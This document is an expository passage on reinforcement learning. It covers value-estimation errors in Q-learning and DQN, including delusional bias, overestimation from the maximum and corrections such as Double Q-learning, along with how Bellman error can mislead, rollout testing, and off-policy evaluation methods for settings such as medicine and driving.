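Large networks can avoid this behaviour because they can give the two points nearly independent values. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018, *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*) accept that deep networks and techniques such as replay can reduce instability, but still consider deep Q-learning far from robust.

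### Delusional bias

Lu and colleagues identified another source of error, called delusional bias, which can mislead Q-learning even when the values converge. The maximum in the target assumes that the policy will take the best action in the next state. Because the network uses the same parameters for every state, it may be unable to represent a policy that takes all of these assumed actions. The targets then describe the returns of a policy that the program can never follow.

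Their simplest example has four states in a row. Action 2 moves to the next state, except in the fourth, where it earns a reward of 2 and ends the episode. Action 1 earns 0.3 in the first state and then moves to the fourth with probability 0.1. In the other states, action 1 ends the episode with no reward. Rewards are not discounted, so the best policy takes action 2 four times and earns 2.

The value function has two parameters. It gives action 1 a value of 0 in both the second and third states, and gives action 2 a value of 0.8θ₁ in the second and −θ₁ in the third. Choosing action 2 therefore requires a positive θ₁ in the second state and a negative θ₁ in the third. No parameter setting allows both, so the function cannot express the policy that earns 2. The best policy it can express takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the fourth, and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

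Q-learning does not find this policy either. With random actions in half of the decisions, it settles on one that earns only 0.3. A negative θ₁ gives action 2 a high estimate in the third state, which raises the target for action 2 in the second state. Fitting that target pushes θ₁ upwards, which lowers the third-state estimate that the target was based on. The fourth state also uses −θ₁, and the resulting compromise gives action 2 in that state an estimate of about 0.24, when its true value is 2. Action 1 has an estimate of about 0.28, so the policy takes action 1 and earns nothing more.

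The function could express the better policy, and Q-learning found it when Lu and colleagues removed the updates that relied on incompatible choices. They also constructed a case in which training with γ = 1 gives a policy with lower undiscounted return than training with γ = 0. A designer who raises γ to give distant harm more weight could therefore get a worse policy even when distant harm is counted in full.

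Their complete remedy records which action choices each value depends on and discards incompatible combinations. It needs a table of values, so it does not scale to DQN. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) instead adds a penalty to the training loss whenever another action's value exceeds that of the action assumed in an earlier target. It reports better scores in a variety of Atari games, sometimes by a wide margin, and concludes that delusion occurs in practice. This evidence is indirect, since the penalty might also help by making training steadier.

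### Small Bellman errors, large value errors

A falling training loss is the most visible sign of progress, and it is tempting to treat it as a measure of accuracy. To see why it isn't one, write the estimate as the true value plus a value error Δ. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cancel, and the Bellman error is

$$\epsilon(s,a)=\Delta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

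If every estimate is too high by 100 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. Now take a second set of estimates, which are alternately 1 too high and 1 too low along the car's path. Their Bellman error is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 in size. The first set looks twice as good by Bellman error, although its value error is 100 times as large. (In a task with an end, the last step gives the first set away, because nothing follows it and the whole error of 100 shows. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that raises the average Bellman error only from 1 to 1.1.)

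An error of 100 in every action value matters only if another component uses the values themselves, for example to call a human operator when the expected return falls below a limit.

Missing data can hide errors in value estimates. Suppose the records include cars entering a bend, with a reward of 0, but no data from the bend, where the policy would crash and lose 1,000 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of entering the bend is −990. A network that gives a value of 0 both to entering the bend and to being in it still has a Bellman error of zero on the recorded transition. So does any network that values entering the bend at 0.99 times the value of being in it.

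In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters with neural networks. They trained networks to predict the returns of fixed, expert policies for five simulated robots, and estimated the true values by running those policies. The simulators are deterministic, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, adjusting both sides of the equation at once. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, held the target fixed as DQN does. Some of the data came from the expert policies, and the rest from versions with increasing amounts of random noise in their actions.

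| Robot and data | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
| Humanoid, expert | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Humanoid, noisiest | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are percentages of the average true value. From expert data to the noisiest HalfCheetah data, the direct method's Bellman error fell to a tenth of its level, while its value error rose from 3% to 50%. Fitted Q-evaluation had smaller value errors than the direct method on every noisy dataset, even though its Bellman errors were much larger.

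Even among networks trained by the same method, a lower Bellman error does not always mean a lower value error. For the direct method, Fujimoto and colleagues found correlations between the two of 0.74 to 0.99 on expert data, but negative correlations for all five robots on data with a little noise. The training loss of fitted Q-evaluation predicted value error no better than the Bellman error did, and its correlation with value error on the noisy data was −0.90 for one robot, Walker2d. DQN's loss has the same form, apart from the maximum, so there is little reason to trust it more.

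Randomness in the environment also makes it hard to distinguish a correct estimate from a wrong one by its mean squared error against the actual returns. The true value of proceeding on a clear road at the junction is 9, but because of the rare collisions, an estimate of 9 has a mean squared error of 999. An estimate of 10 has a mean squared error of 1,000, and on records without a collision its error is zero.

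In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) remove most of this noise by training a second model to predict the average target for each state and action. They then measure how far the value estimates are from that prediction on records held back from training. They used this measure to choose among 100 trained networks for each of 12 Atari datasets. On a scale where 0% means picking the five worst policies and 100% the five best, its choices averaged between 65% and 95%, depending on the game, compared with 47% to 87% for the ordinary Bellman error.

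These results show that the Bellman error can still be used to choose between candidates, under conditions that Zitovsky and colleagues state. At least one candidate must have a low Bellman error. In a small test where none did, the candidate with the lowest error earned a return of 0.185, while the best candidate earned 0.953. The data must also cover every action in every state. If the rarest state-action pair makes up one record in 10,000 and γ = 0.99, their theorem allows a value error of up to 10,000 times the Bellman error, a bound far too loose to certify a particular network as accurate.

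### Measuring value error with rollouts

To find the value error directly, a tester runs the policy and compares the returns with the predictions. The tester first freezes the network and the policy, and switches off any random exploration that the finished system won't use. The predictions and the rollouts must be for the same policy. For DQN this is the greedy policy, so Nagarajan and colleagues define overestimation as an estimate above the greedy policy's expected return.

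Next, the tester samples starting states, which should cover the whole operating domain because rollouts that always begin at the usual starting point mostly check common situations. In each sampled state, the tester records the network's prediction for an action, takes that action, and follows the frozen policy until the episode ends. By including actions that the policy would not choose, the tester can check whether the network ranks them correctly.

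The tester must compute the return with the same reward function and γ used in training. If a task has no natural end, the tester has to cut off the rollouts at some step *T*. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the rewards after step *T* can change the return by at most 100 × 0.99ᵀ, so rollouts of 688 steps keep the error below 0.1.

For each sampled state and action, the prediction minus the average return estimates the value error. The average of these differences is the bias, and their standard deviation is the spread. Part of the spread comes from randomness in the rollouts. With *m* independent rollouts per state, this randomness adds the variance of the returns divided by *m* to the variance of the differences, so the tester should subtract that amount.

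Both figures need to be broken down by region of the state space. In the earlier low-sun example, the true value is 10 in good light and −10 in low sun. An estimate of 9 in any light has a bias of −1 in good light, which accounts for 95% of crossings, and +19 in low sun, so the overall bias is zero. Testers should define the regions before looking at the results, using conditions that a hazard analysis has already identified, because a tester who searches through enough subdivisions will find one that looks bad by chance.

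When harm is rare, measuring the average return accurately takes many rollouts. Returns on the ordinary clear road have a standard deviation of about 32, so estimating their average to within one point at 95% confidence takes roughly 3,800 rollouts. Those would include only about four collisions, too few for the usual confidence interval formula to be reliable. A smaller test may well contain no collision, in which case every return is 10 and the formula gives a zero-width interval around the wrong value. Returns from states in the same episode are also correlated, so the interval should treat each episode, not each state, as one observation.

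### Variation between training runs

All of this describes one trained network. A number called the seed determines the random starting parameters, exploration and batches used in training, so the same program with another seed produces a different network. For example, Zitovsky and colleagues used three seeds to produce three datasets for the game Breakout. When they used the ordinary Bellman error to choose policies, its score ranged from 43% to 77% across the datasets.

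The tester should therefore train several networks from scratch, each with a different random seed, and repeat the measurement on each. Suppose five seeds give biases of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 points. The average is 5, and the 95% confidence interval computed from these five results runs from about −2 to 12. Pooling all the rollouts as if they came from one network would give a much narrower interval, but it would ignore the differences between seeds. With so few runs, the tester should report every result, because the 15 matters more here than the average. Nagarajan and colleagues used five seeds per game and Fujimoto and colleagues used ten, which is enough to compare methods but too few to show much about a bad result that occurs once in 50 training runs.

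The interval across seeds describes the training procedure, so it is relevant if the manufacturer plans to retrain the network. The system on the road will use one particular network, which needs to be measured separately. If that network is chosen because it scored best of the five, the same score would overestimate its performance, so it needs to be evaluated on fresh rollouts.

### States that the rollouts never reach

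Rollouts measure value error only in the states they visit. If the policy reaches some hazardous region once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 ordinary rollouts have a 90% chance of missing it. A policy may also avoid a region because its value estimates there are too low, and then its own behaviour never exposes the error. If a gust of wind or a sensor fault later puts the system there, the policy will rely on unchecked values.

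In a simulator, the tester can start rollouts directly in such states, if someone has thought of them and the simulator models them properly. Doing this on a real road or in a hospital is rarely acceptable, so the tester has to work from records of what other people did.

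## Reducing the overestimation caused by taking the maximum

Q-learning and DQN build their targets from the highest estimate in the next state. If the estimates contain random errors, the highest one probably ranks first partly because its error is positive. The targets are therefore too high on average, even if each estimate alone is as likely to be too low as too high.

### The size of the bias

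Suppose a state offers *n* actions with the same true value, and each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. If we scatter *n* random points on a line from 0 to 1, they divide it on average into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the highest point lies at *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. Stretching the line so that it runs from −ε to ε gives the average error of the highest estimate:

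$$c=-\varepsilon+2\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{n+1}=\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) derived this formula in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. With ε = 1, the excess is 0.33 for two actions, 0.6 for four and 0.92 for the 25 treatments in the sepsis benchmark.

The excess is smaller when one action is clearly better. With two actions whose true values differ by 1, it falls from 0.33 to 0.04, and it is zero when they differ by more than 2ε. The bias is therefore largest in states where the choice of action matters least, but bootstrapping carries it back to earlier states, where the choice may matter a great deal.

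If every state offers four equally good actions and the errors keep recurring, each update adds 0.6 to the excess *b* already present in the next state and multiplies the sum by γ:

$$b\leftarrow\gamma(b+c)$$

With γ = 0.99, an initially correct value is 0.59 too high after one pass, 1.18 after two, 5.7 after ten and 38 after a hundred. The excess settles at γ*c*/(1 − γ) = 59.4, compared with 5.4 for γ = 0.9. These figures are a worst case, because most tasks have some states with a clear best action.

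Such an excess can keep a robot from finding its goal. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before. The correct values shrink by a factor of γ with each step away from the goal, so the robot can reach it by moving toward higher values. If the bias adds more at each step than discounting removes, the values rise with distance instead. Thrun and Schwartz show that this happens when γ is greater than 1/(1 + *c*), so an excess of *c* = 0.05 per update rules out any γ above about 0.95. In another worst-case calculation, for a 60-step route with five actions, they expect learning to fail if ε exceeds 0.0094, or about 1% of the reward.

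They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.98. With their best function approximator, learning failed completely at 0.98. A high discount factor can also slow learning for other reasons, so this result alone doesn't prove their explanation. But in one of the less successful set-ups, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

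More data reduces the bias only slowly. In *ADDQ*, Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) analysed a small decision problem with normally distributed rewards and proved a lower bound on the bias that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples per action, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

### Double Q-learning

*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the problem on roulette. The learner can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away for a reward of $0. After a bet, the learner returns to the same table, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The best decision is to walk away, so the true optimal value of a typical bet is −$0.053.

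Q-learning updated every action in each of 100,000 rounds. With a step size of 1/*n*, it then valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size of 1/*n*^0.8, the values were still between $9.58 and $9.64. After so many rounds, the random error in the average payout of a single bet is only about two cents, so most of the excess must come from early rounds, when a few lucky wins raised the maximum in every target. With γ = 0.95, a step size of 1/*n* removes less than half of an early error in 100,000 updates.

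Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two tables, A and B, and to update one of them at each step, chosen at random. The update for table A is

$$Q_A(s,a)\leftarrow Q_A(s,a)+\alpha\big[R+\gamma\,Q_B(s',a^*)-Q_A(s,a)\big],\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}Q_A(s',a')$$

To update table A, Double Q-learning selects the next action using A and takes that action's value from table B. The update for B swaps the roles. The two tables are updated from separate experiences, so a lucky error that makes an action look good in A does not make it look good in B. In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly.

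The double estimate can be too low. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and the errors in both tables are uniform between −1 and 1. Table A ranks the worse action first in one case out of eight. Table B's estimate for the selected action is right on average, so the double estimate averages 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0 = 0.875. The plain maximum averages 1.04, which is closer to the correct answer of 1. If both actions have a true value of 1, the double estimate has no bias, because both actions are equally good. Van Hasselt proved that both tables still converge to the optimal values, under conditions much like those for Q-learning.

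His other experiment used a small grid in which the shortest route to the end of the episode takes five actions. Each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1, and the action in the goal square gave 5. Averaged over 10,000 repetitions, Double Q-learning collected much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its value for the starting square was not much closer to the correct 0.36 than Q-learning's. The correction had improved the ranking of the actions but left the values almost as wrong, so higher reward is no evidence that the values have become accurate.

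### Double estimates in neural networks

Double DQN applies the idea with as little change to DQN as possible. The main network selects the next action and the target network, its older copy, evaluates it:

$$\text{target}=R+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\theta^-\big)$$

A copy shares many of the original's errors, so using one only partly separates selection from evaluation. *Approximating two value functions instead of one* (2019) reported that Double DQN fully corrected DQN's overestimation in its experiments. But Nagarajan and colleagues found that overestimation remained when they tested Double DQN on 57 Atari games.

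Deep Double Q-learning trains two value functions, each of which evaluates the actions that the other selects. Its developers recommend a version in which the two functions share all layers of the network except the last. Another version uses two separate networks.

To measure overestimation, the team interrupted training every 250,000 steps and ran the current policy for 125,000 steps, taking a random action about one step in a thousand. They averaged the predicted values over all states and actions in the completed episodes and subtracted the average discounted return that followed. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this average, and it covers only actions that the policy takes.

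The shared version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, though often only slightly less. It scored higher in 47 games, and its aggregate score, measured relative to human players, was 31% higher. Its final score in *Seaquest* was about 19,600, compared with 6,400 for Double DQN, but in *Hero* it scored about 18,300, compared with 27,200. Deep Double Q-learning also updates its network half as often as Double DQN, but that doesn't explain the gains, because Double DQN performed about the same when the team halved its update rate.

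Two separate networks reduced overestimation much further and typically produced underestimation. They beat Double DQN overall but scored slightly below the shared version on the two standard aggregate measures. In a test on 11 games, the team gave each value function its own replay buffer, which makes their errors more independent. This lowered the shared version's overestimation again but left its scores mostly unchanged, and the version with separate networks performed poorly. Reducing the bias evidently helps only up to a point, since splitting the data also leaves each network with less to learn from.

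### What other corrections give up

A designer with two or more estimates for each action can also average them or take the lowest. The table below compares these options for a state with two actions. All errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the correct answer is 1 in both columns.

| Estimate of the best action's value | Both actions worth 1 | Actions worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
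| Plain maximum | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Maximum after averaging two estimates | 1.23 | 1.01 |
| Double estimate | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Maximum after taking the lower of two estimates | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The double estimate is best in the first column and averaging is best in the second, so the right correction depends on the state.

Averaging several estimates shrinks the errors but leaves the bias upward, and a large reduction takes many estimates. With four equally good actions, averaging ten independent estimates reduces the excess from 0.6 to about 0.19. Taking the lower of two estimates for each action has the same effect with a fifth as many estimates, but it can make the values too low. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) generalises this approach by taking the lowest of several estimates for each action and then the highest of the results. In the four-action example, two estimates leave a bias of +0.19,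 three give −0.07 and four give −0.24. Changing the number of estimates therefore adjusts the bias, but the best number depends on the number of actions and the noise, which vary from state to state.

Actor-critic methods train one network (the actor) to choose actions and others (the critics) to estimate the values of those actions. They commonly use two critics and take the lower estimate. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that both critics learn from the same data and the same target. Their errors are therefore probably far from independent, and taking the lower of two similar estimates removes little bias.

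ADDQ adjusts the correction separately for each state and action. It keeps two estimates, as Double Q-learning does, but each is an approximate distribution of returns instead of a single average. If the variance for an action is more than 25% above the average for that state, the target gives a weight of 0.75 to the estimate that did not select the next action and 0.25 to the one that did. If the variance is more than 25% below the average, the weights are reversed. Otherwise, both weights are 0.5.

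In a grid designed to mislead both Q-learning and Double Q-learning, Döring and colleagues found much smaller biases with ADDQ. On ten Atari games, ADDQ scored higher than the version with plain estimates and the version with double estimates, and it never failed completely. On simulated robots, it also did better than those two versions, but much worse than the method that takes the lower of two critics' estimates.

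Relying on the variance can be unsafe. The action in the earlier example earns +1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −2,000 in the other. Before the first −2,000, all recorded returns are +1 and their variance is close to zero, so ADDQ would apply its weakest correction to the most dangerous action.

QV-learning avoids taking the maximum. Alongside the action values it learns a value *V* for each state, and the target for both is *R* + γ*V*(*s*′). *V* averages over the actions that the learner took, so an action value that is too high by chance gets no extra weight. However, the values then describe the learner's behaviour, including its exploratory actions, as in SARSA. *Towards unbiased action value estimation in reinforcement learning* (Xue, Kudenko and Khosla, 2026) reports that QV-learning greatly reduces overestimation when values are stored in tables, and that a neural-network version matched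 or beat seven other methods on ten Atari games. However, *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values* (2025) found that QVMAX, the main variant that learns about a different policy from the one it follows, is biased, and that this bias can significantly harm performance.

Another option is to learn the strength of the correction from data. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2025), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, subtract a multiple of the critics' disagreement from their average:

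$$Q_{\text{low}}=\text{average}-k\times\text{standard deviation}$$

With two critics and *k* = 1, this equals the lower of the two estimates. Nauman and colleagues keep a small share of the transitions out of training and adjust *k* to minimise the squared difference between estimates and targets on those transitions. Because the critics are not trained on these transitions, they cannot have fitted the noise in them.

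On 20 simulated robot tasks, this method performed 48% better than always taking the lower estimate with 2 network updates per step, and 27% better with 16. It added less than 4% to the running time. Setting aside up to an eighth of the data did not reduce performance by the end of a million steps, but setting aside half did.

The method assumes that the critics' average is correct for recorded actions. It also tunes *k* using a form of Bellman error, which can be small even when the value error is large. If neither critic was trained on a disaster, both may give the same wrong value. The difference between their values is then zero, so no choice of *k* lowers the estimate.

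### When the bias changes the decision

Overestimating every action's value by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged, as in the junction table with 50 added to every entry. In roulette, the bets were overvalued by almost the same amount, so the overestimation hardly affected the choice between them. But walking away ends the game, so its target contains no maximum and its value stayed at zero. Because the bets' estimated values were above zero, a greedy player would never walk away.

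The same imbalance can arise whenever one action ends the episode and another continues it. Suppose a car with a failing sensor can pull over, which ends the trip with a value of 0, or drive on, which has a true value of −20. If every later state offers four equally good actions with errors of up to 1, driving on could appear to be worth as much as 39. At the junction, the bias instead favours waiting, because waiting continues the episode and proceeding ends it, so an overestimate makes the car wait too long.

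Döring and colleagues describe a task in which overestimation and underestimation can each lead to the wrong choice. One action leads to rewards that are positive on average, another leads to noisier rewards that are negative on average, and a third avoids both. Overestimation can make the noisier action look better, while underestimation can make the good action look worse than the third.

When some error is unavoidable, underestimating the values of unfamiliar actions is usually safer than overestimating them. A greedy policy takes the actions with the highest estimates, so it takes overestimated actions too often. When it passes over an underestimated action, it usually loses only the reward that action would have earned, as long as the alternative is safe. Thrun and Schwartz suggested training networks to predict low values where data are sparse, and methods that learn from fixed records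 now build on this idea.

But underestimating values may also be unsafe. At the junction with the hedge, waiting is worth 2 and proceeding is worth 1, so the car also proceeds if its estimate for waiting is too low by 1.5. A correction that lowers values where the future is uncertain could cause this error, because waiting has the more uncertain future.

Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates. A learner that overestimates an action will try it and see the result, and trying it may be acceptable in a simulator. If the learner underestimates an action, it may never try it again, so the error remains. Nauman and colleagues prove that subtracting more from an average that is already too low increases the error. In their experiments, a pessimistic algorithm did better on a simulated humanoid and an optimistic one did better on a one-legged hopper, so the best degree of pessimism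 may differ between machines.

### Recognising each error

The simplest check for overestimation is to compare the estimates with the highest possible return. At the junction no return can exceed 10, so an estimate of 12 must be too high. However, the check misses any overestimate that stays below the limit. With rewards of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, so an estimate of 89 would pass even if the true value were 30.

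A better test is to compare the predicted values with the average returns from rollouts of the frozen greedy policy. If the predictions exceed the returns, and the gap grows during training while the returns stay flat or fall, the values are too high. To find out whether the maximum is responsible, the designer can retrain with a double estimate. If the predictions then fall towards the returns, the maximum was probably responsible. If they barely move, a more likely cause is missing data or a network that cannot represent the values.

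When values are underestimated, returns are consistently higher than predicted. A rejected action's value may be too low if rollouts that start with it have higher returns than those that start with the chosen action. Values may also be too low if returns improve when the designer takes the minimum over fewer estimates or reduces *k*. In each case the tester should check every action separately, because opposite errors can cancel out.

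When harm is rare, a test can miss it and make a correct value look like an underestimate. If a test on clear roads happens to contain no collision, the correct estimate of 9 for proceeding looks one point too low. A designer who raised the estimate to match the test result would remove the collision risk from the values.

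## Estimating a policy's value from recorded data

Testing a policy with rollouts requires a good simulator or permission to try the policy for real, and hospitals often have neither. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in healthcare, notes that real-time testing is rarely possible because of the risk to patients. *Point-wise Q-value maximization for converging Q-learning in continuous state-spaces* (Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, 2026) gives similar reasons for industry: safety, operating costs and the danger of critical errors during exploration.

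Designers therefore often use records twice, first to learn a policy and then to estimate what that policy would achieve. The second task is called off-policy evaluation because the data come from another policy, the behaviour policy.

### Overvaluing what nobody tried

Q-learning can run on stored transitions, but the maximum in its target may pick an action that nobody took in the next state. If that action's estimated value is too high, a learner that can explore would correct it by trying the action, but a learner limited to fixed records can't, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states.

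Suppose doctors always gave the same one of ten doses in a certain state. That dose is worth 5, and the network estimates it correctly. The other nine are worth 0, and the network's errors for them fall anywhere between −8 and 8. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, the highest of the nine estimates averages 6.4, and there is an 85% chance that at least one exceeds 5. When one does, the greedy policy chooses a dose that nobody has tried in that state, and the network predicts a better result than the doctors get. More records of the usual dose would not correct the errors for the other nine.

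Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues produced the effect in a simulated film recommender in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025). Their records covered 800 films, and another 200 were new. Seven behaviour policies, from poor to nearly optimal, each supplied the data for 30 training runs. An ordinary reward model valued the new films about as highly as the recorded ones. With the two best behaviour policies, all 60 learned policies earned less than 95% of what the behaviour policy behind their data earned. Each recommendation was a separate decision with no later steps, so the effect did not come from bootstrapping.

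### Conservative values and permitted actions

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the training loss. For a single decision with reward *r*, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-Q(s,a))^2\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here *a* is the recorded action, *a*′ is an action from some other policy, such as a random one, and κ sets the penalty's strength. For longer episodes, the usual Q-learning target replaces *r*. The second term pushes the values of all actions down and those of recorded actions back up.

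In an example with two doses, doctors gave one 90% of the time. If *a*′ is chosen at random, κ = 2 and the values are stored in a table, the method estimates the common dose's value at 0.44 above its average reward and the rare dose's at 4 below. The estimate for a dose that doctors never gave falls without limit. Wissmann and colleagues describe the method as an attempt to learn a lower bound, but in this example the bound does not hold for the common dose.

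The penalty also hides the benefit of a rarely given dose that really is 4 points better. Conservative Q-learning therefore works best when the recorded practice is good. In the film experiment, conservative policies broke the 95% limit in 4 of 90 runs with the three best behaviour policies, and in 42 of 90 runs when the behaviour policy was random or somewhat worse.

Other methods limit which actions the policy may take. Batch-constrained Q-learning considers an action only if it is common enough in the records, much as the sepsis benchmark required 20 occurrences. Implicit Q-learning uses only recorded actions to compute its targets. Such limits also make the policy easier to evaluate. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that a policy's value can be estimated reliably only if the policy stays close to recorded practice.

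### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to the episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of episode *i* is a product over its steps:

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_iG_i$$

π is the new policy, π_b the behaviour policy, *N* the number of episodes and *G*ᵢ the return of episode *i*. The estimate is right on average under three assumptions. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the new policy would take. Its probabilities must be known. And the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

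When the estimate fails, the usual reason is that a few episodes have all the weight. Suppose that doctors choose the new policy's action half the time at each of 10 steps. An episode matches the policy at every step with probability 1/1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 episodes match. Each matching episode has a weight of 1,024, and the rest have a weight of 0. If every patient survives and survival counts as a return of 1, the policy's true value is 1, but the estimate is 0.72 if 7 episodes happen to match and 1.33 if 13 do. With 20 steps, there is a 99% chance that no episode matches, and the estimate is then 0 however good the policy is.

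Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the 10-step example, this gives the correct answer of 1 whenever at least one record matches. It needs the same assumptions. Its bias disappears as the data grow. With a single match, however, the estimate is that patient's return, and with no matches it is undefined.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

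$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size equals the number of matching records, about 10. If the policy harms 2% of patients, there is an 82% chance that none of those 10 records shows harm. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. If 900 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is 92.

The effective sample can be small even when episodes are short. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated drug policies for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, with only two decisions per patient. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the records, or about 94 patients, largely because doctors rarely prescribed one of the treatments.

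The effective sample size can fail to show that the policy would choose treatments missing from the data. Suppose the policy would give one patient in five a treatment that doctors never gave such patients. Those patients' records get a weight of 0, but the effective sample size for the others may still be large. The average weight, which should be close to 1, drops to about 0.8, so it is worth checking as well.

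Errors in the behaviour probabilities multiply too. If doctors choose an action half the time at each step and the designer estimates 55%, the weight after 10 steps is 39% of what it should be. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) attributes its more accurate results partly to using the true probabilities. Unlike an online shop, which can log these probabilities, a hospital has to estimate them.

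Sometimes no estimator can be reliable without a very large number of recorded episodes. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs a grid world in which the recorded decisions depend on earlier events. To succeed 90% of the time, even the best possible test needs 43 episodes with 4 steps and 143,982 with 24 steps. The grid world was designed as a worst case, but human decisions usually depend on earlier events too.

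### Predicting the return

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need whole episodes to match. It learns the new policy's action values by repeatedly fitting a function to targets from its previous version:

$$Q_k=\arg\min_Q\sum_{i,t}\Big(Q(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,Q_{k-1}(s_{t+1},a')\Big)^2$$

The target uses the new policy's next action instead of the highest-valued one. The policy's estimated value is the average of the final *Q* over the starting states and the actions the policy would take there. In the 10-step example, about 5,000 records match the policy's action at any given step, and the method combines steps from different patients.

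It therefore assumes that two patients in the same recorded state are interchangeable. It also assumes that the records cover the actions the policy would take and that the function can represent the true values. When the records lack an action, the method extrapolates, as Q-learning does. Extreme rewards can also cause errors. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) ran 400 trials with rewards so extreme that their variance was infinite, and a squared-error method often estimated the mean wrongly.

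A designer might be tempted to skip this step and read the policy's value directly from the network that learned it. In about 450 training runs, Rhee found that such values were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. (These are only ratios between two estimates, because nobody knows the true values for those patients.)

Doubly robust estimation starts from the predicted values and corrects them with the reweighted records:

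$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1N\sum_i\hat V(s_0^i)+\frac1N\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t w_{i,t}\Big[r_t^i-\hat Q(s_t^i,a_t^i)+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1}^i)\Big]$$

Here *w*ᵢ,ₜ is the product of the probability ratios up to step *t*, and *V̂* is the average of *Q̂* over the new policy's actions. The bracketed term is the prediction's error at one recorded step.

Suppose a model predicts that 90% of patients would survive with a new treatment. Of 1,000 recorded patients, doctors chose 100 at random to receive it, so each of the 100 has a weight of 10. Of these, 80 survived rather than the predicted 90. The correction is 10 × (80 − 90) / 1,000 = −0.1, which lowers the estimate to 80%.

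The method needs coverage and complete records of the state, but only the values or the probabilities have to be right, not both. If both are wrong, large weights can magnify the errors. If no record matches the new policy, the correction is zero, and *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) warns that the estimate then depends entirely on the model.

### Benchmarks with known values

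Ordinary records don't show what would have happened under another policy, so researchers compare estimators in simulators, where they can run the policy and measure its value directly. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments, using 10,000 rollouts to find each true value. No estimator was consistently the most accurate. The most successful one, a hybrid of fitted Q-evaluation and reweighting, came within 10% of the lowest error in 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q-evaluation alone did so in 24%, and the best form of importance sampling in 5%.

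They also found that long episodes were not always the main problem. In one comparison, lengthening the episodes made the estimates 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the behaviour policy and the policy being evaluated made them 100 times less accurate. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps, no method that predicts values clearly beat simply using the behaviour policy's average return as the estimate.

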